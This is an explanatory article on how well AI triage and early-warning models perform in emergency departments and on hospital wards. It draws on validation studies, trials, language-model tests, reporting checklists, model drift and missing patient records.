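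The new version still performs differently from place to place. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100. To find 60% of the patients with sepsis, the University of Michigan would have to set the alert at 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. If Michigan used Emory's setting, it would miss many more patients with sepsis than Emory does. Even with the alert set separately for each site, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

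The published accuracy also leaves out some of the patients who matter most at triage, which happens in the first hour, usually before any blood test. The model's scores are unreliable in that hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis within the hour and had no count available. These patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the model's sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

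The result also depends on what is counted. The model had an AUC of 0.82 at Michigan when it was judged once per visit, but 0.72 when the researchers judged every score it produced, at 15-minute intervals through the stay. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that reads only one may expect too much or too little of the model.

After the switch, the old version kept running silently, which let the researchers compare both versions on the same patients. But staff saw the new version's alerts, which could have affected which patients were labelled as having sepsis. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and an alert might prompt a doctor to do both. The new version would then seem more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient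 care. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels after the switch, so the distortion was probably small.

By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first, despite the published evidence against it.

### The 2026 meta-analysis of triage models

The fullest summary of the evidence on triage models is the October 2026 meta-analysis by Ashour and colleagues, which produced the pooled AUC of 0.874 for critical illness in adults. They searched for studies published from 2010 to 2025 and included 27. Thirteen of these reported accuracy, but only four were similar enough to pool, and all four date from 2018 to 2021. In each of the four, the model ranked patients better than conventional triage did, with an AUC 0.065 to 0.120 higher.

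For a hospital considering a model, the 95% prediction interval is more useful than the average. This is the range in which the AUC at a new site would be expected to fall, and it runs from 0.803 to 0.922. The bottom of the range is barely above the 0.797 that conventional triage achieved in one of the four studies. A hospital where the model performs at that level could therefore gain very little, although its nurses' own ranking of patients might also be less accurate than average.

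The interval is wide partly because the studies' results vary, and about 94% of that variation reflects real differences rather than chance. Without the largest study, which used a national registry, that share falls to 47.5%, but the pooled AUC barely changes, at 0.865. The models seem to rank patients fairly well in most places, but four studies are too few to show which hospital features make them work better or worse.

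Ashour and colleagues also assessed 14 studies of prediction models and rated the risk of bias low in one, unclear in seven and high in six. The researchers who ran the studies had generally chosen their patients and predictors well. The weaknesses were in the analysis, where many researchers reported too little about calibration or did not test their model at other hospitals. They reported calibration so inconsistently that Ashour and colleagues could not pool the results.

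In their review, Ashour and colleagues projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical cases per 10,000 visits by multiplying the number of visits by the share of patients who are critically ill and by the model's gain in sensitivity over ordinary triage. Where a study did not report the share, they generally assumed 5% to 10%. At 5%, 10,000 visits include 500 critical patients, so preventing 12 to 38 misses requires a gain of 2.4 to 7.6 percentage points. In a department where only 1% of visits are critical, the same gain would prevent about two to eight misses per 10,000 visits.

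The estimate of 45 to 120 extra false alarms was also calculated from the change in specificity, on the assumption that workload rises in proportion to errors. That assumption may be wrong, because nurses might easily handle ten extra alarms on a quiet shift, but ten on a busy shift might lead them to ignore the next real warning.

### Why a high AUC leaves the number of missed patients open

Wu and colleagues' XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.828 in the group they had previously examined, which appears close to the pooled figure for such models. They used the training patients to set the threshold at a predicted risk of 10.6%. At that threshold, the model flagged 42 of the 64 patients in the group who became critically ill and about 105 of the 489 who did not. A nurse who relied on the flags would have overlooked 22 of the patients who became critically ill, about a third.

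The AUC averages a model's performance over all thresholds, including many that no hospital would use. Two models with the same AUC can therefore miss different numbers of patients even when they raise the same number of false alarms.

Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 visits with 200 critical patients, two models both have an AUC of 0.88 and each flags 10% of the non-critical patients, which means 980 false alarms. In the first model, the scores of critical and non-critical patients follow bell curves of the same width, and it misses about 69 critical patients. In the second, the critical patients' scores are twice as spread out, so more of them lie far above the non-critical patients' scores, and it misses about 49. The AUC does not show this difference of 20 patients.

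The AUC also depends on how easy the comparisons are. Any method can place a patient in shock above one with a sprained ankle, and a set of records with many such pairs will produce a high AUC. Nurses need help mainly with the large middle group at level 3, where patients look alike. Wu and colleagues studied only people who went on to observation or hospital care. This removes many of the easy comparisons, so their AUC may look worse than one from a study of all visitors.

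A hospital can get a more useful answer by setting the threshold in advance and then counting, in its own records, the patients the tool misses. The Epic results show why it should not use a threshold chosen elsewhere.

### Language models on hospital records

Language models raise the same questions, and most of the evidence about them comes from written cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test on hospital records. It used 39,375 emergency visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece, between June 2024 and July 2025. Emergency doctors had triaged every patient with the Emergency Severity Index. The researchers gave seven models each patient's age and symptoms, plus vital signs and level of consciousness where recorded, and asked them to assign an acuity level, choose a clinic and decide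 on admission.

The table compares the models' levels with the doctors'. Weighted kappa measures agreement, penalising large disagreements more than small ones. It equals 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Model | Same level as the doctor | Average shift towards greater urgency, in levels | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.22 | 0.467 |
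| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.38 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.46 | 0.402 |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.67 | 0.304 |
| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.74 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.26 | 0.258 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.15 | 0.176 |

All seven overtriaged on average. Undertriage and overtriage offset each other in an average, and Nedos and colleagues do not report separate rates for them. GPT-5 Instant has the smallest shift in the table but also the weakest agreement, giving the wrong level to 59.9% of patients. If every error was by exactly one level, it ranked about 37% of patients too high and 22% too low. On the same assumption, DeepSeek ranked about 31% too high and 9% too low. The true rates will differ somewhat, because some errors were larger.

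The danger is clearer in the admission decisions, where GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom doctors admitted. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly identified about 75% of the patients admitted and 76% of those sent home. Qwen correctly identified about 79% of those admitted but only 57% of those sent home. Even Claude Sonnet 4, the best at choosing a clinic, did badly with patients who belonged in the resuscitation room or the fast track, sending many of them to internal medicine. It did best with eye patients and children.

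These figures measure agreement with doctors rather than safety. The doctors could see the patient and take any measurement they wanted, while the models had only what someone had typed. Some disagreements may have been the doctors' errors, but the study did not follow patients to find out. The researchers gave every model the same prompt, so a hospital that adapted the prompt to its model might get better results.

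*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study that Rodman helped lead, tested diagnosis instead. For 76 emergency patients in Boston, two experienced physicians and OpenAI's o1 each listed possible diagnoses at triage, after an emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing whether a physician or o1 had written them. One said they could not tell in 84% of cases, and the other in 94%.

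At triage, o1 named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of patients (51), compared with 55% (42) and 50% (38) for the two physicians. The gap narrowed as more information arrived, and by admission the figures were 82%, 79% and 70%. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, Rodman doubts that the model would have done as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

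A correct diagnosis does not determine how urgently a patient needs care. Two people with pneumonia may need different triage levels, and a nurse can put a patient who is barely breathing at level 1 without knowing the cause. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency decisions often depend on triage, immediate treatment and where the patient goes next, rather than on diagnostic accuracy. Another of their experiments, which used teaching cases, comes closer to measuring safety. They counted how many of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss appeared on each list at triage. The typical list from o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, included 92% of them, but this was not significantly better than the results for the older GPT-4 or the physicians.

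The researchers also did not report which patients the model misdiagnosed. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield points out that the errors might be concentrated among older patients, people who don't speak English or those with unusual symptoms. The model misdiagnosed 25 patients at triage, which would have been too few for the researchers to detect such a pattern.

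Later tests support the finding on diagnosis. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* used the records of 154 emergency patients at a Chinese hospital from early 2025. DeepSeek-V3 identified the main diagnosis in 90% of cases, ChatGPT-4o and Grok 3 in 86%, and junior emergency doctors in 77.5%. But Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, found that 21 models were weakest at listing possible diagnoses and stronger at naming the final one. At triage, few facts are available, so anyone making an assessment can usually offer only a long list of possible diagnoses.

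Current models are much more capable than those in the Greek and Boston studies, so their error rates may well be lower than the ones above. Researchers have begun to test how well newer models judge urgency. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, but it used 50 written cases from one specialty. To find out how a current model ranks its own patients, a hospital will probably have to run the test itself.

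### What the checklists require

Readers can find the faults described above only if researchers disclose enough detail. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* explains that many studies of prediction models leave out basic facts, such as which patients the model is for or what it contains. In 2015, a 22-item checklist called TRIPOD set a standard for reporting such studies. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) updated the checklist to cover machine learning.

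TRIPOD+AI asks researchers to state what the model is for, how they developed and tested it, and how well it performed. For triage, Wu and colleagues say a report should give the exact moment of prediction, the information the model may use, the definition of the outcome, and the steps taken to keep later information out. A reader could then notice, for example, that a model presented as a triage tool relies on later information such as a blood test.

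Assessors use PROBAST+AI, by contrast, to judge whether a study's methods are sound. It has 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed the model and 18 on how they evaluated it, according to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied it. Assessors answer each on a scale from "yes" to "no". In the evaluation part, a "no" or "probably no" indicates a high risk of bias.

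*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* describes the four areas that the questions cover. Assessors ask whether the patients represent those the model is meant for, and whether its inputs would be available at the time of use. They check how and when the researchers measured the outcome. In the analysis, they look at sample size, missing data, overfitting and whether information from the test data leaked into the training. The Lille study would do poorly on the questions about patients and overfitting, and the first Epic model would do poorly because it used antibiotic orders.

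Such ratings still depend on the rater. With the original PROBAST, Ashour and colleagues rated one of 14 studies at low risk of bias, while Bala and colleagues rated six of eight at low risk. Both selections include a Korean study of a pediatric model with an AUC of 0.991, which Ashour and colleagues placed in the high-risk group.

A complete report can also describe a weak study. Lansiaux and colleagues followed the TRIPOD guidance for AI, and their paper lists severe overfitting, the tiny share of visits included and the lack of very urgent patients. Neither checklist sets a minimum sensitivity or a maximum number of false alarms, so a hospital that buys a well-documented model must still decide how many missed patients it will accept.

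## What happened when hospitals used triage algorithms

Few researchers have measured what changes for patients once nurses start using a triage model. A systematic review, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, found only six studies published between 2020 and 2025, ranging from 146 to 22,272 patients. Hong, Crowder and colleagues surveyed 40 studies up to April 2026 in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* and still describe the effect on clinical outcomes as poorly defined.

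### TriageGO in three emergency departments

In a much larger study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Andrew Taylor and colleagues looked at TriageGO in three emergency departments of the Yale New Haven system. They compared 83,404 visits in the 180 days before each department adopted the tool with 91,244 visits in the 180 days after.

*What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study, describes the model as a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. The nurse recorded whether she agreed with the suggested triage level and then assigned one herself.

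| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients needing critical care whom nurses recognised | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Patients needing emergency surgery whom nurses recognised | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| Visits at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Visits at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Visits at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Patients counted as needing critical care if they died in hospital or went to intensive care. After the change, nurses recognised 43 more of every 1,000 such patients. They also placed a smaller share of all patients at levels 1 and 2, so the increase did not come from rating patients as more urgent overall. Either nurses had become better at telling sick patients from well ones, or the sick patients in the second period were easier to spot.

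Nurses did not get better at recognizing patients who needed emergency surgery, although the model estimates that risk separately. They still missed about six in ten. Levin and colleagues define emergency surgery as any operation in a dedicated operating room within 12 hours of the decision to admit or discharge. That includes operations for conditions such as appendicitis, where the patient may look stable at triage and the surgeon may be willing to wait a few hours. Some of the misses may therefore have done little harm.

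The biggest change was at the other end of the scale, where visits at level 4 or 5 rose from 19,934 to 32,300. Older patients tended to move up in acuity and younger ones down, and chest pain became more common among the low-acuity patients. Hinson and Levin had hoped for this in their chest pain example, but it is also where a mistake would be most dangerous. The researchers did not follow patients after they left the department, so if someone went home from the fast track and collapsed two days later, the study would probably not have counted it as an error.

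Patients also reached their first care area sooner, and high-acuity patients left for critical care more than two hours sooner. Better triage is unlikely to explain all of the two-hour gain, since Sax and colleagues found that undertriage delayed high-acuity patients by only about 8 minutes on average. The availability of inpatient beds probably contributed too.

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses who often agreed with the tool with nurses who seldom did. Those who often agreed generally did better than the software alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse. The researchers point out that the nurses who often agreed may simply have been better nurses, so the result doesn't show that nurses should agree with the tool more.

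This could happen even if no nurse ever looked at the tool's suggestions. Suppose each decision is a choice between "urgent" and "not urgent", and the tool is right about 80% of patients. A nurse who is right 95% of the time would agree with the tool on 77% of patients, because both would be right on 76% and both wrong on 1%. A nurse who is right 60% of the time would agree on only 56%. As in the study, the nurse who agreed more would be more accurate than the tool, and the other would be less accurate. To learn whether agreeing helps, researchers would have to show the suggestion for some patients and hide it for others. They would also need to check what nurses do when the suggestion is wrong, because that is when automation bias would appear.

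### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

Cheng (2026) grades the evidence from this study as level 2, or "good", in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, a summary for physicians. The study included enough visits to rule out chance as an explanation for the main changes. But a large sample can't separate the software's effects from those of anything else that changed at the same time.

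Season is one possible explanation for the difference, because emergency departments tend to be under more strain in winter. The departments adopted the tool between 19 May 2021 and 4 April 2023. For a department that started on the first date, the "before" period ran from late November to mid-May and the "after" period from mid-May to mid-November. For one that started on the last date, the periods ran from October to April and from April to October. In both cases, researchers would be comparing a winter with a summer, and the first of those winters fell during the COVID-19 pandemic.

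The researchers tried to allow for such differences by adjusting for other factors, after which the fall in the median stay attributed to the tool was 15.6 minutes rather than 19. But they could adjust only for what they had recorded, and a new manager, extra nurses or more beds on the wards might all have shortened stays. Hospitals also tend to buy such tools when their departments are doing especially badly, and departments at their worst often improve somewhat even without a new tool.

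Nurses moved a tenth of all patients from the upper and middle triage levels to the bottom two. The tool very probably caused much of that shift, since its purpose is to suggest such changes and the weather would not lead nurses to make them. It is less certain that the tool reduced waiting times, and nobody knows whether patients ended up healthier.

Before-and-after comparisons can be misleading. *Emergency AI Faces Workflow Barriers* describes a dashboard that Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands gave its emergency staff to predict which patients would need admission. Over the next four months, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours rose from 19.8% to 26.1%, but after adjustment the researchers found no link between the tool and length of stay. Of the 25 staff who answered a survey, about half rarely used the dashboard and 17% never did.

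The Leiden model stayed accurate throughout, but staff had to open it separately from the health record, and a high predicted chance of admission did not trigger any action, such as reserving a bed. Nurses had the most use for an early warning but no authority to admit patients. TriageGO avoided these problems by showing nurses its suggestion on their usual screen when they had to choose a triage level.

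Taylor and Hinson, who co-wrote the TriageGO study, have financial ties to Danaher, whose subsidiary sells the tool. The results may still be right, but a study by people with no stake in the product would be more convincing, especially if it included similar departments that had not yet adopted the tool.

### What the extra visits were worth

The 2026 economic evaluation of TriageGO uses the same visits, so it has the same weaknesses, as well as some new ones. Levin and colleagues took revenue from billing records but did not measure costs. They assumed that the hospitals had a margin of 5.8% of revenue before the change, then estimated costs after it in two ways.

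The hospital manager's method treats 70% of costs as fixed, because the hospital has to staff and equip a department whether or not patients come. Another 20%, mainly supplies and drugs, rises with the number of patients, and the remaining 10% is overtime and agency labour that managers can adjust. Under this method the margin rises from 5.8% to 13.4% of revenue. The second method assigns every visit the same cost as before, and the margin stays at 5.8%.

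Levin and colleagues also calculate the most a hospital could pay for such software without losing the gain. If the tool speeds up a crowded department by 5%, that price is $66.02 a visit by the first method and $4.69 by the second. In a department with no queue of extra patients to treat, it is $8.00, but only if managers cut overtime and agency labour by 5%.

The headline gain of $12.6 million appears too high because it counts every extra visit. The researchers attribute a 5% gain in speed to the tool, which is worth roughly $5.6 million at $66.02 for each of about 85,500 visits. Hospitals would gain this amount only if they earn more by treating more patients.

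The evaluation can help a hospital negotiate a price. It does not measure patients' health, and the extra revenue came from insurers and patients.

### The Istanbul study

The most dramatic claim for a triage tool comes from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, by Erkan Boğa, an emergency physician at a public hospital in Istanbul. The study covered 18,000 adults who came to the emergency department over 23 days in October and November 2024. Nurses triaged 6,000 with Infermedica's software, 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index and 6,000 with the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester system, and 39% lower than with the Emergency Severity Index. Patients waited an average of 15 minutes with Infermedica, 25 with the Emergency Severity Index and 35 with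 the Manchester system.

The paper reporting these results contradicts itself on several important points. If the results were sound, Infermedica's software would be among the most effective innovations in emergency medicine.

Boğa excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment. These patients are the most likely to die in an emergency department, and triage matters most for them. Yet he placed 2,404 of the remaining patients in a "poor risk" category, which he defined as having severely impaired vital signs, life-threatening symptoms or a need for immediate treatment. It is hard to see how so many such patients could have remained after the exclusions.

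The Manchester group also had a much larger share of "poor risk" patients, at 20.0%, compared with 9.9% in the Infermedica group and 10.2% in the Emergency Severity Index group. Randomly allocating 6,000 patients to each group would almost never produce a gap that wide. If only poor-risk patients died, and died at the same rate in every group, this difference alone would give the Manchester group about twice as many deaths as either of the others. Boğa adjusted for vital signs and other factors, but statistical adjustment can't reliably correct for a difference this large.

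He treats the gap partly as a sign that Infermedica assesses severity better. If so, the software influenced the categories, and the larger share of "good risk" patients shows only that it classified more people as low-risk. If the categories depended only on the patients' condition, the groups were different from the start. In either case, the gap doesn't support the claim about deaths.

The paper lists 57 triage errors among 6,000 Infermedica patients, 130 with the Emergency Severity Index and 162 with the Manchester system, but reviewers read only 300 charts from each group. The percentages don't fit 300 charts either. The reported 0.93% falls between two errors (0.67%) and three (1%).

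The satisfaction scores look odd too. Surveys of thousands of real patients usually include at least a few very unhappy ones, but every score here was between 8 and 10 in the Infermedica group, 7 and 9 in the Emergency Severity Index group, and 6 and 8 in the Manchester group. The spread in each group is also what one would get if the three possible scores were equally common.

The study's design is also unclear. Boğa says that a computer randomly allocated patients to the three systems, but later calls the design observational and says it cannot establish cause. He excluded people who visited more than once during the study, although nobody could have known at their first visit that they would return. An ethics committee approved the work in June 2025, seven months after the last patient, as an analysis of routine data with no intervention beyond standard care. But the hospital's standard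 was a three-colour scale, so nurses who used any of the three systems departed from it.

Boğa urges caution and declares no financial ties to the companies. Hospitals should still disregard the mortality result unless he or someone else can explain these discrepancies using the original data.

### Randomised trials in emergency care

A few randomised trials have tested related tools, and the results mostly suggest that changing staff behaviour is harder than predicting patient outcomes.

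In the MARS-ED trial at Maastricht University Medical Center in the Netherlands, researchers randomly assigned 1,303 emergency patients to ordinary care or to care by doctors who could also see a risk score. The score used age, sex and routine blood tests, so it was not available when patients arrived. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the score predicted death within 31 days with an AUC of 0.84, against 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' intuition. Doctors changed the treatment plan for one of the 644 patients whose score they saw, and 45 patients died in each group.

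The doctors saw the score only after examining the patient and making a preliminary plan, so it had little chance to influence their decisions. The score was higher than they had expected for about a quarter of patients, but they still almost never acted on it. A doctor who knows that a patient may die within a month still doesn't know what to change in the patient's immediate care. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths.

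RAPIDxAI, a trial in 12 South Australian emergency departments, tested a tool that gave doctors more specific advice about patients with raised troponin, a protein that leaks into the blood from injured heart muscle. Researchers randomly assigned whole departments to use the tool or not, so that doctors in the same building did not work under two systems. The American College of Cardiology (2024) reports that patients in the departments with the tool received more evidence-based care, with no increase in adverse events. Their heart health after six months was no better than that of patients in the other departments. An investigator quoted in the European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* thinks doctors will probably have to act on the advice more often before outcomes improve.

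The trial closest to triage took place in ambulance control rooms. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in two Swedish regions where one ambulance came free while at least two low-priority patients were waiting. In a randomly chosen half of these cases, software showed the dispatcher which patient it ranked as sickest. The researchers then checked whether the ambulance had gone to the patient whose vital signs were worst when crews later measured them.

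Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of 660 cases with the software and in 62.5% of 585 cases without it. A random choice would have been right 55.7% of the time, because the researchers counted ties as correct. Dispatchers beat chance by about 13 percentage points with the software and about 7 without it. Those with the software followed its advice in 81% of cases, and the researchers estimate that they would have been right in 72.2% if they had always followed it.

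The result is fragile. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers report that changing the random numbers used to fill in missing data can make it significant or not. They had planned for 1,500 cases but stopped at 1,245 so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. The groups were also uneven, which suggests that some dispatchers repeated the request when the software gave them no advice. The trial shows which patient got the ambulance first, but not whether anyone recovered better as a result.

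One large trial, described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, did find fewer deaths. It involved 15,965 patients in emergency or internal medicine departments. Software read each patient's electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, and warned the responsible physician if it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group had died, compared with 4.3% of the others, or roughly one fewer death for every 140 patients. Most of the benefit was among patients the software had classed as high-risk, as would be expected if the warnings prevented deaths.

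The electrocardiogram trial and MARS-ED both tested predictions of death, but only the electrocardiogram trial changed what happened to patients. The most obvious difference is how doctors received the information. The electrocardiogram trial sent a message about a particular patient to the physician responsible, while doctors in the Maastricht trial, MARS-ED, looked at a score for every patient after they had largely made up their minds. Two trials can't prove that this was the reason, but a hospital choosing a triage model would do well to ask who will see the result and what they are supposed to do next.

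### Early warnings on hospital wards

The evidence is better for patients already in hospital beds. In July 2026 researchers at RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers University published a study of the Epic Deterioration Index, a score that Epic's health record software recalculates every 15 minutes from vital signs, blood tests, nurses' assessments and age. When a patient reached the highest-risk category, the software alerted a rapid response team. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals, the share who died fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the system was introduced.

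Those percentages amount to a 24% fall in the odds of death. Adjusting for patients' risk reduced the fall to 18%, so part of the raw improvement came from treating patients who were less ill. This was also a before-and-after study, so other changes over the same period may explain more of it. Staff did behave differently, calling the rapid response team in 37.5% of high-risk stays, up from 25.3%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

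The researchers credit the whole programme for the result. The health system had spent several years testing alerts at one hospital, training staff and monitoring the tool before extending it to the other ten. A hospital that only switched on the same score could easily get a worse result.

A cluster-randomised trial provides stronger evidence for ward alerts in general. It assigned 74 hospital units, with about 60,000 admissions, to either usual care or a warning system based on nurses' entries in patient records. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the units with the system and 0.95% in those with usual care, or one fewer death for every 250 patients.

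Neither result can be applied to the triage desk. Ward patients have usually had blood tests, and the software can track their condition over hours or days, while a new arrival may have only one set of vital signs and no record. An alert on a ward can also summon a team whose job is to respond, whereas a triage nurse who raises a patient's level may only be moving them up the queue for a bed.

### How a working model becomes unreliable

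Each of these results describes a tool over a limited period. A model that was safe when a hospital adopted it can get worse because the patients or the records change while the model stays the same. Researchers call this drift. Updates and outages cause similar problems more suddenly.

| What changes | Example | Early sign | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | A nearby hospital closes and its older patients start arriving | The average age and the share of patients flagged both rise | Check calibration on recent visits |
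| Recording | The hospital introduces a new menu of complaints | One input suddenly shifts or is often blank | Correct the input, or pause the tool |
| Practice | Intensive care becomes stricter about whom it admits | Predicted risks exceed actual admissions, although the inputs look normal | Decide whether the outcome label still means the same thing, then recalibrate |
| Software | The supplier installs a new version | The same patient gets a different score | Run both versions on the same patients and reset the threshold |
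| Data connection | Vital signs stop reaching the model | There are fewer scores than arrivals, or the scores use old measurements | Return to the written triage scale |

*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) trained models on records from Mass General Brigham in Boston and tested them on records from Duke in North Carolina. A model trained on a single year of data lost 11.5% of its performance within two years, while one designed to withstand drift lost 2.64%.

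Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, found drift in a model that predicts which patients with chronic illnesses are likely to need hospital care. The model uses each patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme measured in the blood. In March 2023 Clalit's laboratories switched to a new testing kit that gave different values, although patients' health had not changed. The model's inputs shifted gradually, because a patient's old value stayed in the record until the next test. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes how Clalit's monitoring system detected the shift in mid-2023.

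Clalit found the problem by monitoring the model's inputs. Waiting for predictions to go wrong would probably have taken longer, because serious outcomes are rare. Suppose a small emergency department sees 1,000 patients a month, of whom 20 need critical care, and the model's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%. The number of missed patients would rise from about four a month to six, which could easily be chance. The department would need roughly 64 critical patients, or three months of visits, before the expected rise was twice the usual random variation. A change in the share of all patients the model flags could be visible within days.

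A hospital still needs to check outcomes, because every input can look normal even after a change in practice. It helps to choose an outcome that is known quickly. In the Swedish ambulance trial, a committee compared the software's scores with the vital signs that crews measured soon afterwards. Early in the trial, the committee thought performance might be declining, so the researchers retrained the model on newer data in December 2021. They updated it again in June 2024, when the second region joined. Spangler and colleagues found no steady decline between updates over nearly four years.

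Retraining has its own risk if the tool is working. As in the earlier example of asthma attacks, prompt treatment can prevent the outcome the model predicted, so a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records. Retraining on those records would lower the model's scores for similar patients. Hospitals can reduce this problem by storing each score with what staff did in response.

Sudden changes in the data call for quicker action. *dashi* (2026), which presents software for detecting shifts in health data, recommends an urgent review, then new thresholds if there are too few recent records for retraining. It also recommends restricting or freezing the tool until the hospital knows the tool is safe. Whatever monitoring the law requires of the manufacturer, a hospital should decide in advance who has the authority to restrict or freeze the tool at any hour.

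Updates are easier to manage because someone chooses to install them. A new version may be more accurate overall but still do worse for some patients, and a score of 30 may no longer mean the same thing. The safest approach is to run the new version silently beside the old one for a few weeks and review the patients for whom their results differ. This is harder with a language model that runs on the supplier's computers, because the supplier may change it without the hospital installing anything. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of changes, and staff can submit the same written test cases every week to see whether the answers have changed.

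A complete outage is usually obvious, since the nurse sees no suggestion and uses the written scale. A partial failure can do more damage. If blood pressures stop arriving and the software fills the gaps with normal values, a patient in shock will look healthier than they are, and the suggestion will look like any other. Hospitals can guard against this by having the software show which measurements it used and when staff took them. They can also send an invented patient with a known score through the system every few minutes and sound an alarm if the score is wrong or missing. Nurses will also need regular practice at triage without the tool, because after years of relying on it, a department may have staff who have never worked a busy shift without it.

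## Patients whose medical history is missing or incomplete

Even when every data connection works, the software may have very little information about a patient. The hospital may not hold the patient's history, or staff may not yet have gathered facts about the present illness, such as symptoms or blood results. Both are often missing for new arrivals. Staff can usually collect the facts about the present illness within a few hours, but they may never obtain the history.

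### History the hospital does not hold

A migrant may have a long medical record in another country. The triage nurse may be unable to open the record of someone who usually goes to a hospital across town. A person who seldom sees a doctor may have heart disease that isn't in any record because nobody has diagnosed it. If a patient arrives unidentified, staff don't know whose record to look for. An unidentified patient who is unconscious will probably be assigned level 1 whatever their history, so missing history matters more for someone who is awake but too confused to give a name.

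Incomplete records are normal in the United States. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, compared a Florida research network's health records with insurance claims, which list the care an insurer paid for wherever it took place. On average, the network's records captured about 20% of a patient's encounters with health services. The researchers left out patients whose records captured none, so the average for all patients may be lower. The average in a Louisiana network was 31%.

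A hospital's records may lack even a visit from the same week if the patient went to a different hospital. *Assessing Revisit Risk in Emergency Department Patients* cites an analysis of several American states in which 8.2% of emergency patients came back within 72 hours, and 32% of those return visits were to a different institution. The second hospital may not have the results of tests done two days earlier, and the first may count the patient as someone who went home and stayed well.

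### How a blank record comes to look like good health

Many models represent a past diagnosis as a yes-or-no column. The software enters "yes" if it finds the diagnosis code in the record and "no" if it doesn't. *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling* (Kar, Bessette and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. If another hospital diagnosed it, the local record has no code and the model treats the patient as not having it. A nurse who saw an empty file would know to ask about the patient's history, but the model receives the same "no" for a healthy patient and for one whose history is missing.

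These errors nearly always make patients look healthier than they are. Lee and colleagues calculated each patient's Charlson index, a score that rises with the burden of chronic illness, from the network's records alone and again with the insurance claims added. The records alone understated the score by an average of 2.24 points when they captured less than 10% of a patient's encounters, and by 0.34 points when they captured at least 80%.

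Training can strengthen a model's association between a thin record and good health, because healthy patients often do have thin records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, and drug orders on nearly seven times as many. A model trained on such records would learn that people with little in their files tend to do well, and would then give a low risk score to a migrant with heart failure whose history is missing.

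An invented model with two inputs shows how much one missing diagnosis can matter:

log-odds = −4 + 0.8 × (abnormal pulse) + 1.5 × (known heart disease)

Each item in brackets is 1 if the record shows it and 0 if not. Log-odds express risk in a form that lets a model add the contributions of different facts. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts the total into the probability of a critical event.

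| Pulse | Heart disease in the record | Log-odds | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | −4.0 | 1.8% |
| Normal | Yes | −2.5 | 7.6% |
| Abnormal | No | −3.2 | 3.9% |
| Abnormal | Yes | −1.7 | 15.4% |

Suppose the hospital sets the alert threshold at a risk of 10%. A man with an abnormal pulse and heart disease on file has a risk of 15.4%, so the nurse sees an alert. If he falls ill in another city, where the hospital has no record of his heart disease, the model puts his risk at 3.9% and no alert appears.

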